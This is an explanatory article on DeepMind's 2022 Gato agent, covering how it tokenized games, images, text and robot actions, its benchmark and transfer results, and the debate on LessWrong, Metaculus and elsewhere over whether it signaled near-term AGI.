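# DeepMind's Gato and the 2022 dispute over whether it signaled near-term AGI

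## What Gato was and what DeepMind measured

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, presented on May 12, 2022. It used a single set of weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it trains) to play Atari video games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Other networks had already learned several tasks at once, including MultiModel, which handled eight in speech, images and text in 2017. Gato's range was much wider, and *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described it as the agent trained on the most varied decision-making tasks. Within days, readers disagreed about whether Gato's results amounted to an early form of artificial general intelligence.

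Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most kinds of task, although not everyone who argued over Gato used the term that way. Many people's "timelines", their estimates of when AGI will arrive, were already shortening in the spring of 2022, meaning that they expected AGI sooner. In *Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought?*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours pointed to PaLM, a Google language model that could explain jokes, and DALL-E 2, an image generator with a grasp of artistic styles. On April 12, a month before Gato, Leong (2022) noted in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their date for the first AGI six years closer, to 2036.

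### One sequence for words, pictures and movements

Gato is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer predicts the next token in a sequence. In a language model, tokens are mostly pieces of words. DeepMind's idea was to turn everything else an agent perceives or does into tokens too, so that one network could learn from all of it.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate conversion for each kind of data. Text becomes integers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word piece in a fixed vocabulary. An image becomes a sequence of 16-by-16-pixel patches, ordered left to right and top to bottom, and a small image-processing network turns each patch into a list of numbers that the transformer can use. A button press on a game controller is already an integer and remains one, between 0 and 1,023.

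Joint angles and torques take more work to convert into tokens because they vary continuously. The software brings each value into the range from −1 to 1, divides that range into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin's number to keep these tokens separate from text tokens. For example, a motor command of 0.5 falls into bin 768 (counting from zero) and becomes token 32,768. The tokens are then placed in time order, with the observation first at each step, then a separator, then the action.

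Gato learned by imitation learning, also called behavioral cloning: a model trains to predict the actions recorded in demonstrations. For a batch of sequences, the training loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

L = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct token s_l, given all the tokens before it in sequence b. The factor m(b, l) equals 1 where the token is text or a recorded action and 0 elsewhere. Only errors on text and actions therefore count, while image patches and sensor readings serve as context. Gato did not learn to predict the next frame of a game. It also did not use reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Reed and colleagues chose purely supervised training for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why RL could not be used as well.

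Many tasks produce data in the same format, as when the same simulated arm may have to open a drawer or close it. DeepMind used prompts to show Gato which task to perform. The researchers began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode by the same demonstrator on the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of an episode, where the finished goal is often visible. When they tested Gato on control tasks, they prompted it by default with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

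After the prompt, Gato acts in a loop. The game or simulator supplies an observation, which the software converts into tokens and adds to the sequence. Gato then produces an action one token at a time. The software converts the completed action into a button press or a set of motor commands, the environment advances one step, and the next observation arrives.

### Size, data and the meaning of "expert"

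The full model had 1.18 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, compared with 540 billion for PaLM, from the same spring. DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. The robot arm needed a command every 0.05 seconds, and Gato still overran that limit by about 0.01 seconds on the robots' graphics cards. Training took about four days and used roughly 520 billion tokens (a million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens).

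Control data made up 85.3% of an average training batch, and vision and language data made up the other 14.7%. Plain text alone accounted for 6.7%, far less than for a language model such as PaLM, which matters when judging Gato's conversation.

In these experiments, "expert" means the specialist program that supplied the demonstrations for a task, usually an RL agent and rarely a human. For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a separate agent for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the demonstrator was a scripted bot with access to information hidden from an ordinary player. The agent that demonstrated four tasks with a simulated arm had itself learned from human demonstrations. The researchers mainly kept episodes that reached at least 80% of the demonstrator's best sustained average.

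Gato's training is therefore also a case of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the behavior of one or more others. The trial and error had already happened in hundreds of separate runs, and Gato's contribution was to hold the results in one network.

### A worked example: how much of a game fits

A transformer can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Gato's context window held 1,024 tokens, which is more restrictive than it may sound because a single moment of a video game uses many tokens.

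Reed and colleagues illustrate their image format in an appendix with a picture of 80 by 64 pixels. It divides into 5 × 4 = 20 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with one token per patch. They do not label the picture as an Atari screen, but if it is one, the separator and one token for the joystick action bring each time step to 22 tokens. The 1,024-token window would then hold 46 complete steps.

Gato's context window may have held as few as 26 Atari steps. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built an open model on Gato's pattern that uses only two tokens per step. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, they say its window holds 19 times as many Atari steps as Gato's. If they compared windows with equal numbers of tokens, Gato needed about 38 tokens per step and could hold 26 steps. Whatever the number of steps, the window covers only about a twentieth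 of an average episode, since the 63,400 episodes in the main Atari dataset contain about 1.26 billion tokens, or nearly 20,000 each.

The limit was tighter for the robot. A block-stacking episode lasts 400 steps and takes up about 62,000 tokens, or 156 per step. Only six steps, or 0.3 seconds of movement, fit in the context window. DeepMind cut the context length to 1 on the real arm to save time. In simulated tests, DeepMind also used a memory technique called Transformer-XL, which carries over some information from earlier in the sequence, although Gato had not trained with it.

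Gato could not learn a new game from a few examples in its prompt, the way large language models can learn a new text task. Reed and colleagues call learning from the prompt the ideal, but explain that memory limits and the length of the demonstrations ruled it out. For new tasks they instead used fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model on a small set of data for one task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the fine-tuned model is no longer quite the same model that performs Gato's other tasks.

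### Results on the tasks in its training

DeepMind ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and placed its average score on a scale from random play to the expert:

normalized score = 100% × (Gato − random) ÷ (expert − random)

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks, the figure most widely repeated in the press and on forums. A score of 50% means performance halfway between random moves and the specialist program, not success in half of the attempts.

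Reed and colleagues list 596 control tasks and eight vision and language datasets, for a total of 604. Because the eight datasets have no expert score, the share should be calculated out of the 596 control tasks, or 595 without the real robot. This raises the share only slightly, from about 74.5% to 75.5%.

Gato's task total depends on what counts as one task. The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics exercises, accounts for 110 entries because versions of the same exercise with camera images instead of joint readings, or with randomly altered bodies, are counted separately. Another 254 are levels of DM Lab, a first-person 3D environment. All the DM Lab demonstrations came from one agent that had trained on 18 tasks, which DeepMind then ran on every level without further training. On most of these levels, the "expert" that Gato was compared with had therefore never trained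 on the level itself.

The Atari results are easier to interpret because they can be compared with human scores. Gato equaled or beat the average human score on 23 games and more than doubled it on 11 of them. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44 of 51 games. In the other seven, the demonstrators themselves scored below the human average, so the Atari-only network did about as well as imitation allowed. Gato, which had to learn its other tasks as well, reached the human average on 21 fewer games. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato might do better, which is plausible, but they did not train one.

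Results elsewhere varied. On BabyAI, Gato passed 80% of the expert's score on nearly all levels and reached 75% on the hardest, where two earlier systems trained on that level alone had scored 77% and 90%. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated arm, it passed 50% of the expert's score on 44 of 45 tasks but 90% on only three. A network with 79 million parameters, trained only on Meta-World data, succeeded in 96.6% of attempts across all 50 of the benchmark's tasks. The comparison is loose because success rates and normalized scores are different measures and the smaller network's data came from a different setup, but it does show that the method worked well for a narrower job at a fifteenth of Gato's size.

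DeepMind also tested Gato on a real robot, which had to stack blocks of shapes that were absent from the training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, against 49% for an earlier system that only stacked blocks. Its success rate ranged from 24.5% to 76.5% across the five groups of shapes. Gato was 11 points ahead of the earlier system on one group, six behind on another and about level on the rest. With 200 attempts per group, the overall lead of 1.2 points is a tie, which is still a respectable result for a network that also handled hundreds of other tasks.

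Language was Gato's weak point. Reed and colleagues call its dialogue and captioning "rudimentary" and offer samples instead of benchmark scores. Gato captioned one photograph "Man biting a kite while standing on a construction site". Although they picked the conversations by hand, they describe Gato's replies as often superficial or factually wrong. When asked for a poem, Gato answered that it did not know exactly what to write.

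DeepMind also compared three sizes of the model, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. When trained on the same amount of data, the larger models scored clearly higher on average across the control domains. This trend fits the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing methods will reach general intelligence with larger models, more data and more computing power. But the evidence comes from three models, all small by the standards of 2022, and from tasks that were in the training data.

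### Four tasks it had not seen

DeepMind tested whether training on many tasks helps a model learn a new one. Researchers call the effect of learning one task on performance at another "transfer", which is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. DeepMind removed all data for four tasks before training, then fine-tuned the model on a limited number of demonstrations of each. To save computing power, it used the 364-million-parameter model instead of the full Gato.

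For every task, the researchers compared four models. One had trained on all the remaining data, one only on data from the same domain (such as other Atari games), and one only on images and text. The fourth started with random weights.

| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Images and text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up: swing a pole upright on a moving cart | Best | Second | No better than scratch |
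| Assembly: a Meta-World task for a simulated arm | Best, by a smaller margin | Close second | Worse than scratch |
| Apple foraging: a DM Lab navigation task | No gain over same domain | Close to the maximum reward of 19 | Better than scratch |
| Atari boxing | Worse than scratch | Worse than scratch | Worse than scratch |

Cartpole and assembly, neither of which uses images, are the best evidence for a general benefit, since data from other domains helped beyond what related tasks provided. In apple foraging, nearly all the benefit came from related levels. Captions and photographs also helped there, perhaps because DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural and the network could reuse what it had learned about pictures.

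However, a network with no prior training learned the Atari game Boxing better than any of the pretrained ones. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks very different from the rest of the data. If so, it must also look different from the other Atari games, because pretraining on those did not help either.

DeepMind tested Gato on only four held-out tasks, and Gato had trained on many tasks from the same family as each one. DeepMind did not hold out an entire domain for testing. The scoring was also lenient for every model in the comparison, because the researchers tested each one at intervals during fine-tuning and reported its best smoothed result.

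### Fine-tuning the robot

The robot experiments were the best evidence that Gato could adapt quickly. DeepMind fine-tuned the full model on demonstrations with block shapes it had held out of the training data. With ten episodes, Gato matched the expert, a program trained in simulation and then transferred to the real robot arm. It did better than the expert with 100 or 1,000 episodes, but with 5,000 its performance fell slightly from its peak. In simulation, the larger models generally needed fewer episodes to adapt, and the smallest of the three did clearly worse than the others.

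In a further test, the researchers wanted Gato to stack a blue block on a green one, though all its stacking data showed red on blue. They recorded 500 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D mouse, which took two hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained only on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It tended to move toward the blue block and sometimes set it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

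The gap is large, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of generalist training, because Gato had already trained on hundreds of thousands of stacking episodes and the baseline had trained on none. A network pretrained only on stacking would have been a closer comparison.

DeepMind did train such a network for the simulated version of the original red-on-blue test, again at 364 million parameters, and it performed best overall, ahead of the model trained on all the data. Another variant, trained only on Control Suite data, also beat the generalist both before any fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. Reed and colleagues inferred that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to the robot. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, an October 2022 survey, similarly concluded from the results as a whole that Gato did not yet fully benefit from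 sharing one network among its tasks, though its developers expected larger gains with more scale.

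## May 2022: the case that Gato was early AGI

DeepMind published the Gato paper on May 12, 2022. That day, two members of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks, posted links to it within about half an hour of each other. The two threads drew more than a hundred comments in total. The best-known exchange about Gato, however, started with a news site.

### "The Game is Over!"

In *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (The Next Web, May 13, 2022), the journalist Tristan Greene called Gato perhaps the most advanced system of its kind but argued that it led nowhere near AGI. He compared it to a console that stores 600 video games, rather than one game that a person can play in 600 ways. DeepMind had pursued AGI for over a decade and OpenAI since 2015. Greene thought that neither had built an AI that could learn new things without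 training, and that AGI probably would not arrive "in our lifetimes".

Greene also called Gato a bundle of narrow models, which misdescribes how it is built, since one set of weights handles every task. Whether Gato gains anything over a bundle of separate models is a harder question, which machine-learning researchers soon raised.

Nando de Freitas, a research leader at DeepMind and one of Gato's authors, answered Greene on Twitter on May 14. The Next Web printed his thread in full. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote, and most people who repeated the thread quoted only that. He went on to say that models still had to become bigger, safer, more efficient to compute and faster at producing output. They also needed "smarter memory", more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as sound), "INNOVATIVE DATA", and the ability to learn from both live and recorded experience.

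Much of this list matches Gato's weaknesses, including its short context window and its reliance on recordings. De Freitas named S4, a type of network designed to handle very long sequences, as an example of the research he wanted. He wrote that solving such problems "is what will deliver AGI".

He did rule out one kind of research, which he called philosophy about symbols. Some researchers hold that neural networks will never reason reliably unless people build in a way to handle symbols, such as the variables and rules of algebra. De Freitas replied that symbols are tools in the world, and that big networks have no trouble creating and using them. He agreed with the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, though he considered it sweet. The lesson is that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

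He thought AGI required no new conceptual breakthrough, but he did not call Gato AGI or say when AGI would arrive. Greene took him to mean that AGI was close, and replied that it was still decades away, perhaps centuries. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that AI needs symbolic methods, responded in the first issue of his newsletter.

De Freitas's claim in the thread is weaker than its tone suggests. "Smarter memory" and "innovative data" could describe almost any advance except a return to symbolic AI, so it is hard to say what result would have proved him wrong.

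### "Sub-human-level AGI"

On LessWrong, a user named Yitz asked whether it would be fair to call Gato AGI, though not yet superintelligent, noting that it scored above 50% of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studied AI timelines and had posted one of the two links, answered, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI."

Whether Gato was early AGI depends on the definition. One commenter looked up the forum's entry on AGI, which begins by describing a machine that behaves intelligently over many domains. Gato fit that description. But the entry also describes a flexible learning ability that lets a system tackle entirely new domains, and the commenter was unsure whether Gato had it. DeepMind had never tested Gato on a whole domain that was absent from its training. Others settled on the term "proto-AGI".

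Another commenter objected that Gato could not plan. Unlike Dreamer, an RL agent that uses a model of its environment, Gato could not predict the results of several courses of action and choose among them. Someone replied that Gato was a transformer trained to predict tokens, so nothing prevented it from simulating outcomes. But Gato's training had not taught it to predict what a game or a robot's camera would show next. The objection was therefore sound for Gato itself, though a successor could easily have been trained to make those predictions too.

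### David Udell's argument

David Udell made the most detailed version of the case in a LessWrong post on May 15. He wrote it in a hurry at a workshop on AI timelines, after noticing the exchange between Yitz and Kokotajlo. He said his confidence was low, called the post a deliberate overreach and begged readers to explain why he was wrong.

Udell used "subhuman AGI" to mean an AI that performs many disparate tasks at levels "only modestly below typical human performance". He admitted that this stretched the term, since people usually reserve AGI for systems equal to humans.

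He argued that Gato was a small version of models that would soon follow. It had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and DeepMind had kept it small only so that it could control a robot in real time. He considered the specific tasks incidental too, because DeepMind could have chosen others.

Udell called the robot experiments a crucial data point. After ten episodes of fine-tuning, Gato had matched the expert at stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes. He thought it needed fine-tuning only because its context window was too short to hold useful demonstrations. A model with a longer window might learn a new task from its prompt.

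He was most alarmed by how little effort the design seemed to have taken. Gato was more or less a small language model used as a generalist, and nobody had closely tuned its architecture for the job. "AGI is here, and it wasn't that hard to engineer," he wrote. If a rough version worked this well, optimized versions would plausibly do much better.

Finally, Udell reasoned that the most valuable part of a secret is that it exists, and DeepMind had now shown everyone that a plain transformer could do all this. He expected many companies to race toward AGI for profit, which would make it far harder for them to agree to slow down for safety. He concluded that if the race was starting, timelines were "extraordinarily short".

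The steps are not equally strong. Gato was indeed small by choice, and its design was simple. DeepMind had less freedom to choose tasks than Udell suggests, because each control task needed good demonstrations, and it usually had to train a specialist agent to produce them. The robot result is weaker evidence than it looks, since the "expert" had not trained on the new shapes either. Nobody had tested whether a longer context window would let Gato learn from its prompt.

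Udell also did not apply his own definition consistently. He defined subhuman AGI by comparison with people, but he compared Gato with other AI models when he applied the label. Compared with people, Gato had a mixed record. It reached the average human score on 23 of 51 Atari games, and its conversation was far below any adult's. The warning about a race still holds, because it requires only that other laboratories find the approach promising.

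Udell conceded that Gato was nothing like human-grade AGI and that it had the same basic limits as GPT-3. Language models of the time could reason well in one sentence and contradict themselves in the next, and he expected Gato's successors to be just as uneven in the physical world. He thought even a scaled-up Gato would fail to control a humanoid robot on arbitrary tasks in unfamiliar places.

He also made forecasts for the next ten years, on the condition that regulators did not ban the products in advance:

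- Engineers would solve self-driving and customer-service chatbots.
- By 2032, AI would pass an average-case Turing test, in which it has to seem human in ordinary conversation, but would still fail an adversarial one, in which the judge tries to expose it.
- Factory robots would improve enough to work in households and fast-food restaurants.
- Websites would become much more than fixed text, images and video, and people would begin to make serious use of ways to control computers other than a keyboard and mouse.

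The Turing test forecast is the easiest to check, because it has a date and says what AI would still be unable to do.

### Why many tasks no longer seemed to be a problem

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and prominent advocate of the scaling hypothesis, gave a reason to take Gato seriously that did not depend on calling it AGI. He pointed out that learning several Atari games at once used to be very hard, because changing a network's weights to improve play in one game could worsen play in the others. Less than four years earlier, researchers had considered it a triumph when PopArt, a technique that puts the rewards of different games on a common scale, helped one network play 57 games with mediocre results.

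DeepMind trained Gato on all its tasks at once and did nothing special to keep them apart. Gwern concluded that learning many tasks together was "just another blessing of scale", meaning one more problem that goes away as models grow. Earlier transformer agents had suggested this, but none had shown it across so many kinds of task. He was shocked by how unsurprising the results were to anyone who already accepted the scaling hypothesis.

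However, some of the improvement over earlier work that Gwern credited to scale may have come from the switch to imitation. PopArt addressed a problem in RL, where a game that awards thousands of points can dominate training over one that awards ten. Gato imitated recorded actions and never learned from rewards, so it could not have that problem.

Learning many tasks still seemed to hurt performance, since Gato did clearly worse on Atari than DeepMind's Atari-only network of the same size. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that such shortfalls mattered little compared with whether performance would keep rising with size. GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, had set almost no records on tasks that it attempted without fine-tuning, and its successor GPT-2 was often no better than specialized systems. This is a fair point about small prototypes in general, but it leaves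 open whether Gato would improve with size as the GPT models had.

### A $50,000 model

How far DeepMind could scale Gato was partly a question of money. Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power used in AI, estimated the cost of training it. DeepMind had used 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for four days:

256 chips × 96 hours × $2 per chip-hour = $49,152

By the same method, Heim estimated that PaLM cost more than $11 million to train, over 220 times as much as Gato. He calculated that with PaLM's computing budget, DeepMind could have trained a Gato 106 times larger, with about 125 billion parameters. He based this on DeepMind's Chinchilla study, published that spring, which showed how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more data.

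The estimate supported Udell's view of Gato as a miniature, since a company that could afford PaLM could afford a far larger Gato. But Heim's figure covers only the final training run at rental prices. It leaves out the specialist agents that produced the demonstrations, each of which needed its own training run. A model with 125 billion parameters would also have needed several times as much data, and Heim wondered whether data would be the bottleneck. A model that size would also have been far too slow to control DeepMind's robot in real time.

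Another LessWrong commenter, asked what a Gato with 100 times the parameters, data and variety could do, gave a 95% probability that nobody would build one, because the training data would be too hard to produce. The same commenter gave a 50% chance that a version 1,000 times larger could handle, or quickly learn, almost any problem of the length it had trained on. Later in 2022, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that the company was scaling Gato up.

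### Whose timelines changed

Udell wrote that Gato had surprised him and that he had shortened his timelines. Some of his readers were badly shaken. One, who worked on machine learning at a company, asked in the comments whether there was any point in starting a PhD on AI safety, or in having children.

Kokotajlo was calmer, although he had called Gato subhuman AGI. In his own post of May 12 he wrote that the result was "already priced in", so he could accept that label without changing his forecast of when AGI would arrive. He was somewhat surprised that such a small model worked so well. He later added that people were right to be alarmed about AGI but should have been alarmed before, and that Gato merely had an eye-catching title.

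Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, took a similar line. When the Metaculus forecast for AGI dropped on the day of Gato's release, he tweeted "I didn't update off this" and mocked the forecasters for needing such an obvious prompt. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky had never published dated probabilities that anyone could score. In the comments on the post, Kokotajlo agreed that Yudkowsky barely had a track record, and said much the same of himself. But he defended the substance of the tweet, arguing that Gato had only combined components that researchers had already published. Jotto999's objection applies to anyone who says afterwards that they expected a result, because readers cannot check the claim without an earlier forecast.

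Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who did not work on the Gato paper, also kept his AGI timelines unchanged, but for a different reason. After a brief look at the results, he wrote that it was no surprise that one network could learn many tasks. If nothing else, the network could devote a tenth of its capacity, about 100 million parameters, to each domain, which is plenty for the kinds of task Gato performed. DeepMind's Meta-World network supports his point, since it did very well with 79 million parameters.

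Shah expected that for some time it would be more useful to build separate networks that call on one another as tools. He had little interest in an agent that was worse than the specialists at most tasks and no better at anything new. He would have been interested in a new ability that came from the combination, such as a robot that could follow an arrow a person drew on a picture to show it what to do, but he saw nothing like that in Gato.

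Shah did believe that scaling could produce AI that transforms the economy. He thought the algorithms of 2020 could be enough, given an enormous amount of computing power, suitable data and some engineering, and he suggested 2045 as a median date. He also expected single networks to overtake combinations of specialist models on one task after another as models and datasets grew. Someone who had been less sure about scaling replied that Gato had removed one of the last barriers to treating AGI as a matter of scaling up. The two differed mainly in what they had believed before May 12.

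### The Metaculus forecast

The change in opinion is easiest to measure on Metaculus, where the question that moved most that spring asked when the first "weakly general AI" would be publicly known. This was the forecast whose six-year drop Leong had noted in April. To count, a single system had to do four things:

- pass a Turing test;
- do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can resolve only with common sense;
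- solve the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The system also had to be unified, so a team could not simply join four specialized programs together. It had to be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question.

Gato came nowhere near meeting these conditions, but it was directly relevant to the question. David Johnston, one of the forecasters, explained why in a comment on Jotto999's post. He had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. If nobody found the combination interesting, AI might acquire each skill long before a single system had them all. Gato combined these kinds of task, which removed his doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. His reasoning was sound, but it concerned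 the wording of the question more than the distance to human-level AI.

Most of the forecast's fall that spring came before Gato. The median had been October 2042, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a blog post on prediction markets, reported that it had fallen to 2033. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) records repeated later checks of the median, with dates.

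| Date of reading | Median forecast for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Before the April fall | October 2042 |
| April 12 | 2036 |
| April 18 | 2033 |
| April 21 | January 30, 2032 |
| *May 12* | *DeepMind releases Gato* |
| June 19 | January 9, 2029 |
| July 3 | March 21, 2029 |

The forecast fell by almost 11 years before Gato and by about three more between late April and mid-June, so the earlier fall made up nearly four-fifths of the total. That share may be smaller if measured to the low point in May, because Yudkowsky recalled a drop of around five years when Gato was released. If he was right, the forecast had partly recovered by June.

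Alexander linked the April fall to DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, but he was puzzled that they had halved the predicted time remaining when earlier advances had seemed just as exciting. He wondered whether alarm on LessWrong, which many of the forecasters read, had spread to Metaculus. A commenter on Leong's post noticed that about 60 new forecasters had joined within a few days, an increase of roughly 20%. Some of the fall may therefore reflect the views of new forecasters rather than existing ones changing their minds. The forecast had also been as early as 2032 in November 2020, before moving later again.

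Metaculus had a second, stricter question about "general AI", which also required robotic skill and a harder Turing test. Gato seems to have affected this forecast more. The median was still 2045 on April 20, according to a commenter on *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, but was 2035 in May after Gato's release. Reports that Gato had brought AGI a decade closer referred to this question. The weaker question's median had shifted mostly in April. Neither question had resolved by July 2026, when the medians were September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stricter one.

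## May and June 2022: the case that Gato showed little, and the replies

While forecasters on Metaculus were changing their predicted dates for AGI, several people with experience in machine learning argued that Gato gave little reason to do so. They accepted DeepMind's measurements but disputed their implications.

### A cloud drive full of specialists

A machine-learning researcher replied at length in the comments to Udell's plea for criticism. The researcher was "thoroughly underwhelmed" by Gato and could not see what the paper was meant to demonstrate. Regulars on the chat server of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, had reacted similarly. One said the work was three years overdue, and another thought the word "general" in the title was making people panic.

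The researcher thought DeepMind had clearly distilled a large number of trained agents into one small network, but that Gato clearly did nothing beyond that, such as using what it learned from one task to get better at another. The researcher compared Gato to a cloud drive that holds all the specialist models, plus a little script that picks which one to run, so that prompting Gato is like choosing a file from the drive. The researcher also argued that a person still has to do the fine-tuning for a new task, whereas even a weak AGI would know how to fine-tune itself.

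Unlike Greene, the researcher accepted that Gato was a single network, but asked what anyone gained from that.

The researcher described DeepMind's transfer results as mostly or entirely negative, which goes too far. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a friendlier summary of the paper, called the same results fascinating because the fine-tuned model beat models trained only on the new task in three of four cases. The two readings differ because they use different baselines. Nobody disputed that related tasks help, so the test of the researcher's claim is whether pretraining on everything beats pretraining on related tasks alone. The results on that test were mixed, since pretraining on everything did better on only two of the four tasks and did worse on simulated block stacking.

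The criticism of the robot experiment was stronger. Gato had matched the expert after ten episodes, but those episodes showed it the test shapes, which the expert had never trained on, so the expert's score was only a baseline for fine-tuned models to beat. Lee and colleagues had already fine-tuned models on recorded data for the same stacking task, also with real robots, and the researcher thought their results were broadly similar. Ten episodes is still very few, but Udell was wrong to conclude that Gato had caught up with the best robot software available.

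The researcher also proposed an alternative to Gato that would take less computing power. DeepMind already had the specialists, because it had to train them before it could train Gato. For a new task, it could pick the specialist closest to that task and use all its computing power to fine-tune that one. DeepMind would not have to train Gato, and each step of fine-tuning would take less computation because most specialists are much smaller. The researcher did not know whether this would work in general, but thought DeepMind should have compared Gato with it.

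Another commenter replied that the specialists are not always available. Demonstrations can come from people, from programs whose owners will not share them, or from agents that have since been deleted. Some demonstrators also depend on information that exists only in a simulator. Gato's data included an example, the BabyAI bot, which could see things hidden from an ordinary player. A model that had learned to imitate the bot might be useful without that information, which a script that loaded the bot would still need. Kokotajlo suggested that people could fly drones around a warehouse to record demonstrations for a model to copy.

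The researcher answered that Gato's control results were what had excited everyone, and that these improved when DeepMind left out the other data. That was true of Atari and block stacking, but not of the cartpole and assembly tasks. Training on a group of similar tasks was already common, and the researcher expected it to remain a better use of computing power than training on everything.

In *A Generalist Agent New DeepMind Publication*, one of the two LessWrong threads opened on the day of the release, a commenter described how a generalist could still be useful. A company could fine-tune it for each new task, then distill the result into a smaller, cheaper network once the task was common enough to justify the expense.

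The weak transfer did not bother Kokotajlo, who would have been a bit surprised to see much of it in such a small model trained on so few tasks. He expected transfer to appear as models grew, and a cloud drive would then be worse than a generalist, because models stored as separate files cannot share what they have learned. The researcher assumed that Gato would improve with scale, since "anything worth doing improves with scale", but wanted to know whether to use such a system, and so asked whether it would ever be the best method for its cost. Kokotajlo said that this was "definitely not the question I care about". He wanted to know what such systems would eventually be able to do.

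The criticism was sound advice for engineers in 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI timelines, which depend on whether unrelated data becomes more helpful as models grow. DeepMind could have tested this by repeating the held-out tasks with models of several sizes, but it used only one size.

### How general was the generalist?

Oliver Sourbut went through the transfer results in more detail in a post on the Alignment Forum. He wrote as a devil's advocate because he had not seen anyone else take that side, and he warned that his considered view might differ. He expected major advances in AI agents in the 2020s and 2030s but didn't think Gato was a step toward them.

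Sourbut thought the paper's main finding was that fine-tuning was fast when the model had already trained on closely related tasks and slow when it had not, and that unrelated training could make fine-tuning worse, as with the Atari game Boxing. This pattern fits most of the results, though not those for cartpole and assembly.

He suggested two possible explanations for any benefit from unrelated data. The network might have learned a better way to process images, or early training of any kind might move its weights into a range that makes further training easier. Neither explanation fits cartpole and assembly well, since those tasks do not use images and pretraining on images and text alone did not help with them.

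Sourbut also compared Gato with DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning almost a decade earlier. DQN needed no demonstrations. It used a separate network for each game, with only about a million parameters and just the four most recent frames as input. The later version of DQN had a quarter as much practice per game as Gato's Atari demonstrators. Sourbut concluded that Gato, with roughly a thousand times as many parameters, was not a small network with surprising abilities.

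That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because Gato did far more than play one game. Even if each of its 596 control tasks needed a separate network of 2 million parameters, the full set would come to

596 × 2 million ≈ 1.19 billion parameters,

almost exactly Gato's size. Gato therefore saved little space over a collection of small networks, but it did not waste much either. The comparison also leaves out how well each system played, and the agents that demonstrated Atari for Gato were much stronger than DQN.

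Sourbut suspected that Gato recognized which domain it was in from the pattern of the tokens, then handled each domain mostly separately. Text, images and motor commands each form a distinctive pattern once the software has turned them into tokens. If he was right, the script that picks a file from the cloud drive would be a fairly good description of what the network had learned to do. He admitted that this was speculation and that the real structure would be messier.

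Sourbut listed experiments that could change his mind or test his guess:

- DeepMind could hold out more tasks, including more than one Atari game and some that were unlike anything in the training data. Success on the unfamiliar ones would have changed his view substantially.
- It could compare Gato with each specialist on size and on the computing power needed per action. If Gato came out ahead, he would consider it a useful new method of distillation.
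- It could leave out all image data before training, to see how much of the benefit came from learning to process pictures.
- Researchers could check how early in the network a simple classifier can tell which domain or task Gato is working on.

The last test would not settle the matter by itself. Reed and colleagues explain that Gato's context determines whether it produces text, joint torques or button presses, so any version of it has to detect the domain somehow. To show that Gato handles domains separately, researchers would also need to find parts of the network that matter for one domain and not for others.

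Rohin Shah, who was also unmoved by Gato, offered a different explanation for poor transfer between Atari games. He thought each game varied too little, so a network could learn shortcuts that worked only in that game. Real photographs vary in so many ways that a network has to learn features that are useful elsewhere. He pointed to research on CoinRun, a game with randomized levels, in which a network learned recognizable visual features only for the parts of the game that varied. If Shah was right, the failure on Boxing had more to do with the kind of data than with generalist training, and a model trained on more real-world data might do better.

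### Imitation and planning

The LessWrong commenter who contrasted Gato with Dreamer, an agent that plans with a model of its environment, accepted that a network like Gato could learn to simulate the results of its actions. But the commenter compared such a network to a person who has to do the math to predict how a system will behave, when others can see it intuitively. The commenter argued that an AI with planning built in would be so much faster that it would probably reach AGI first.

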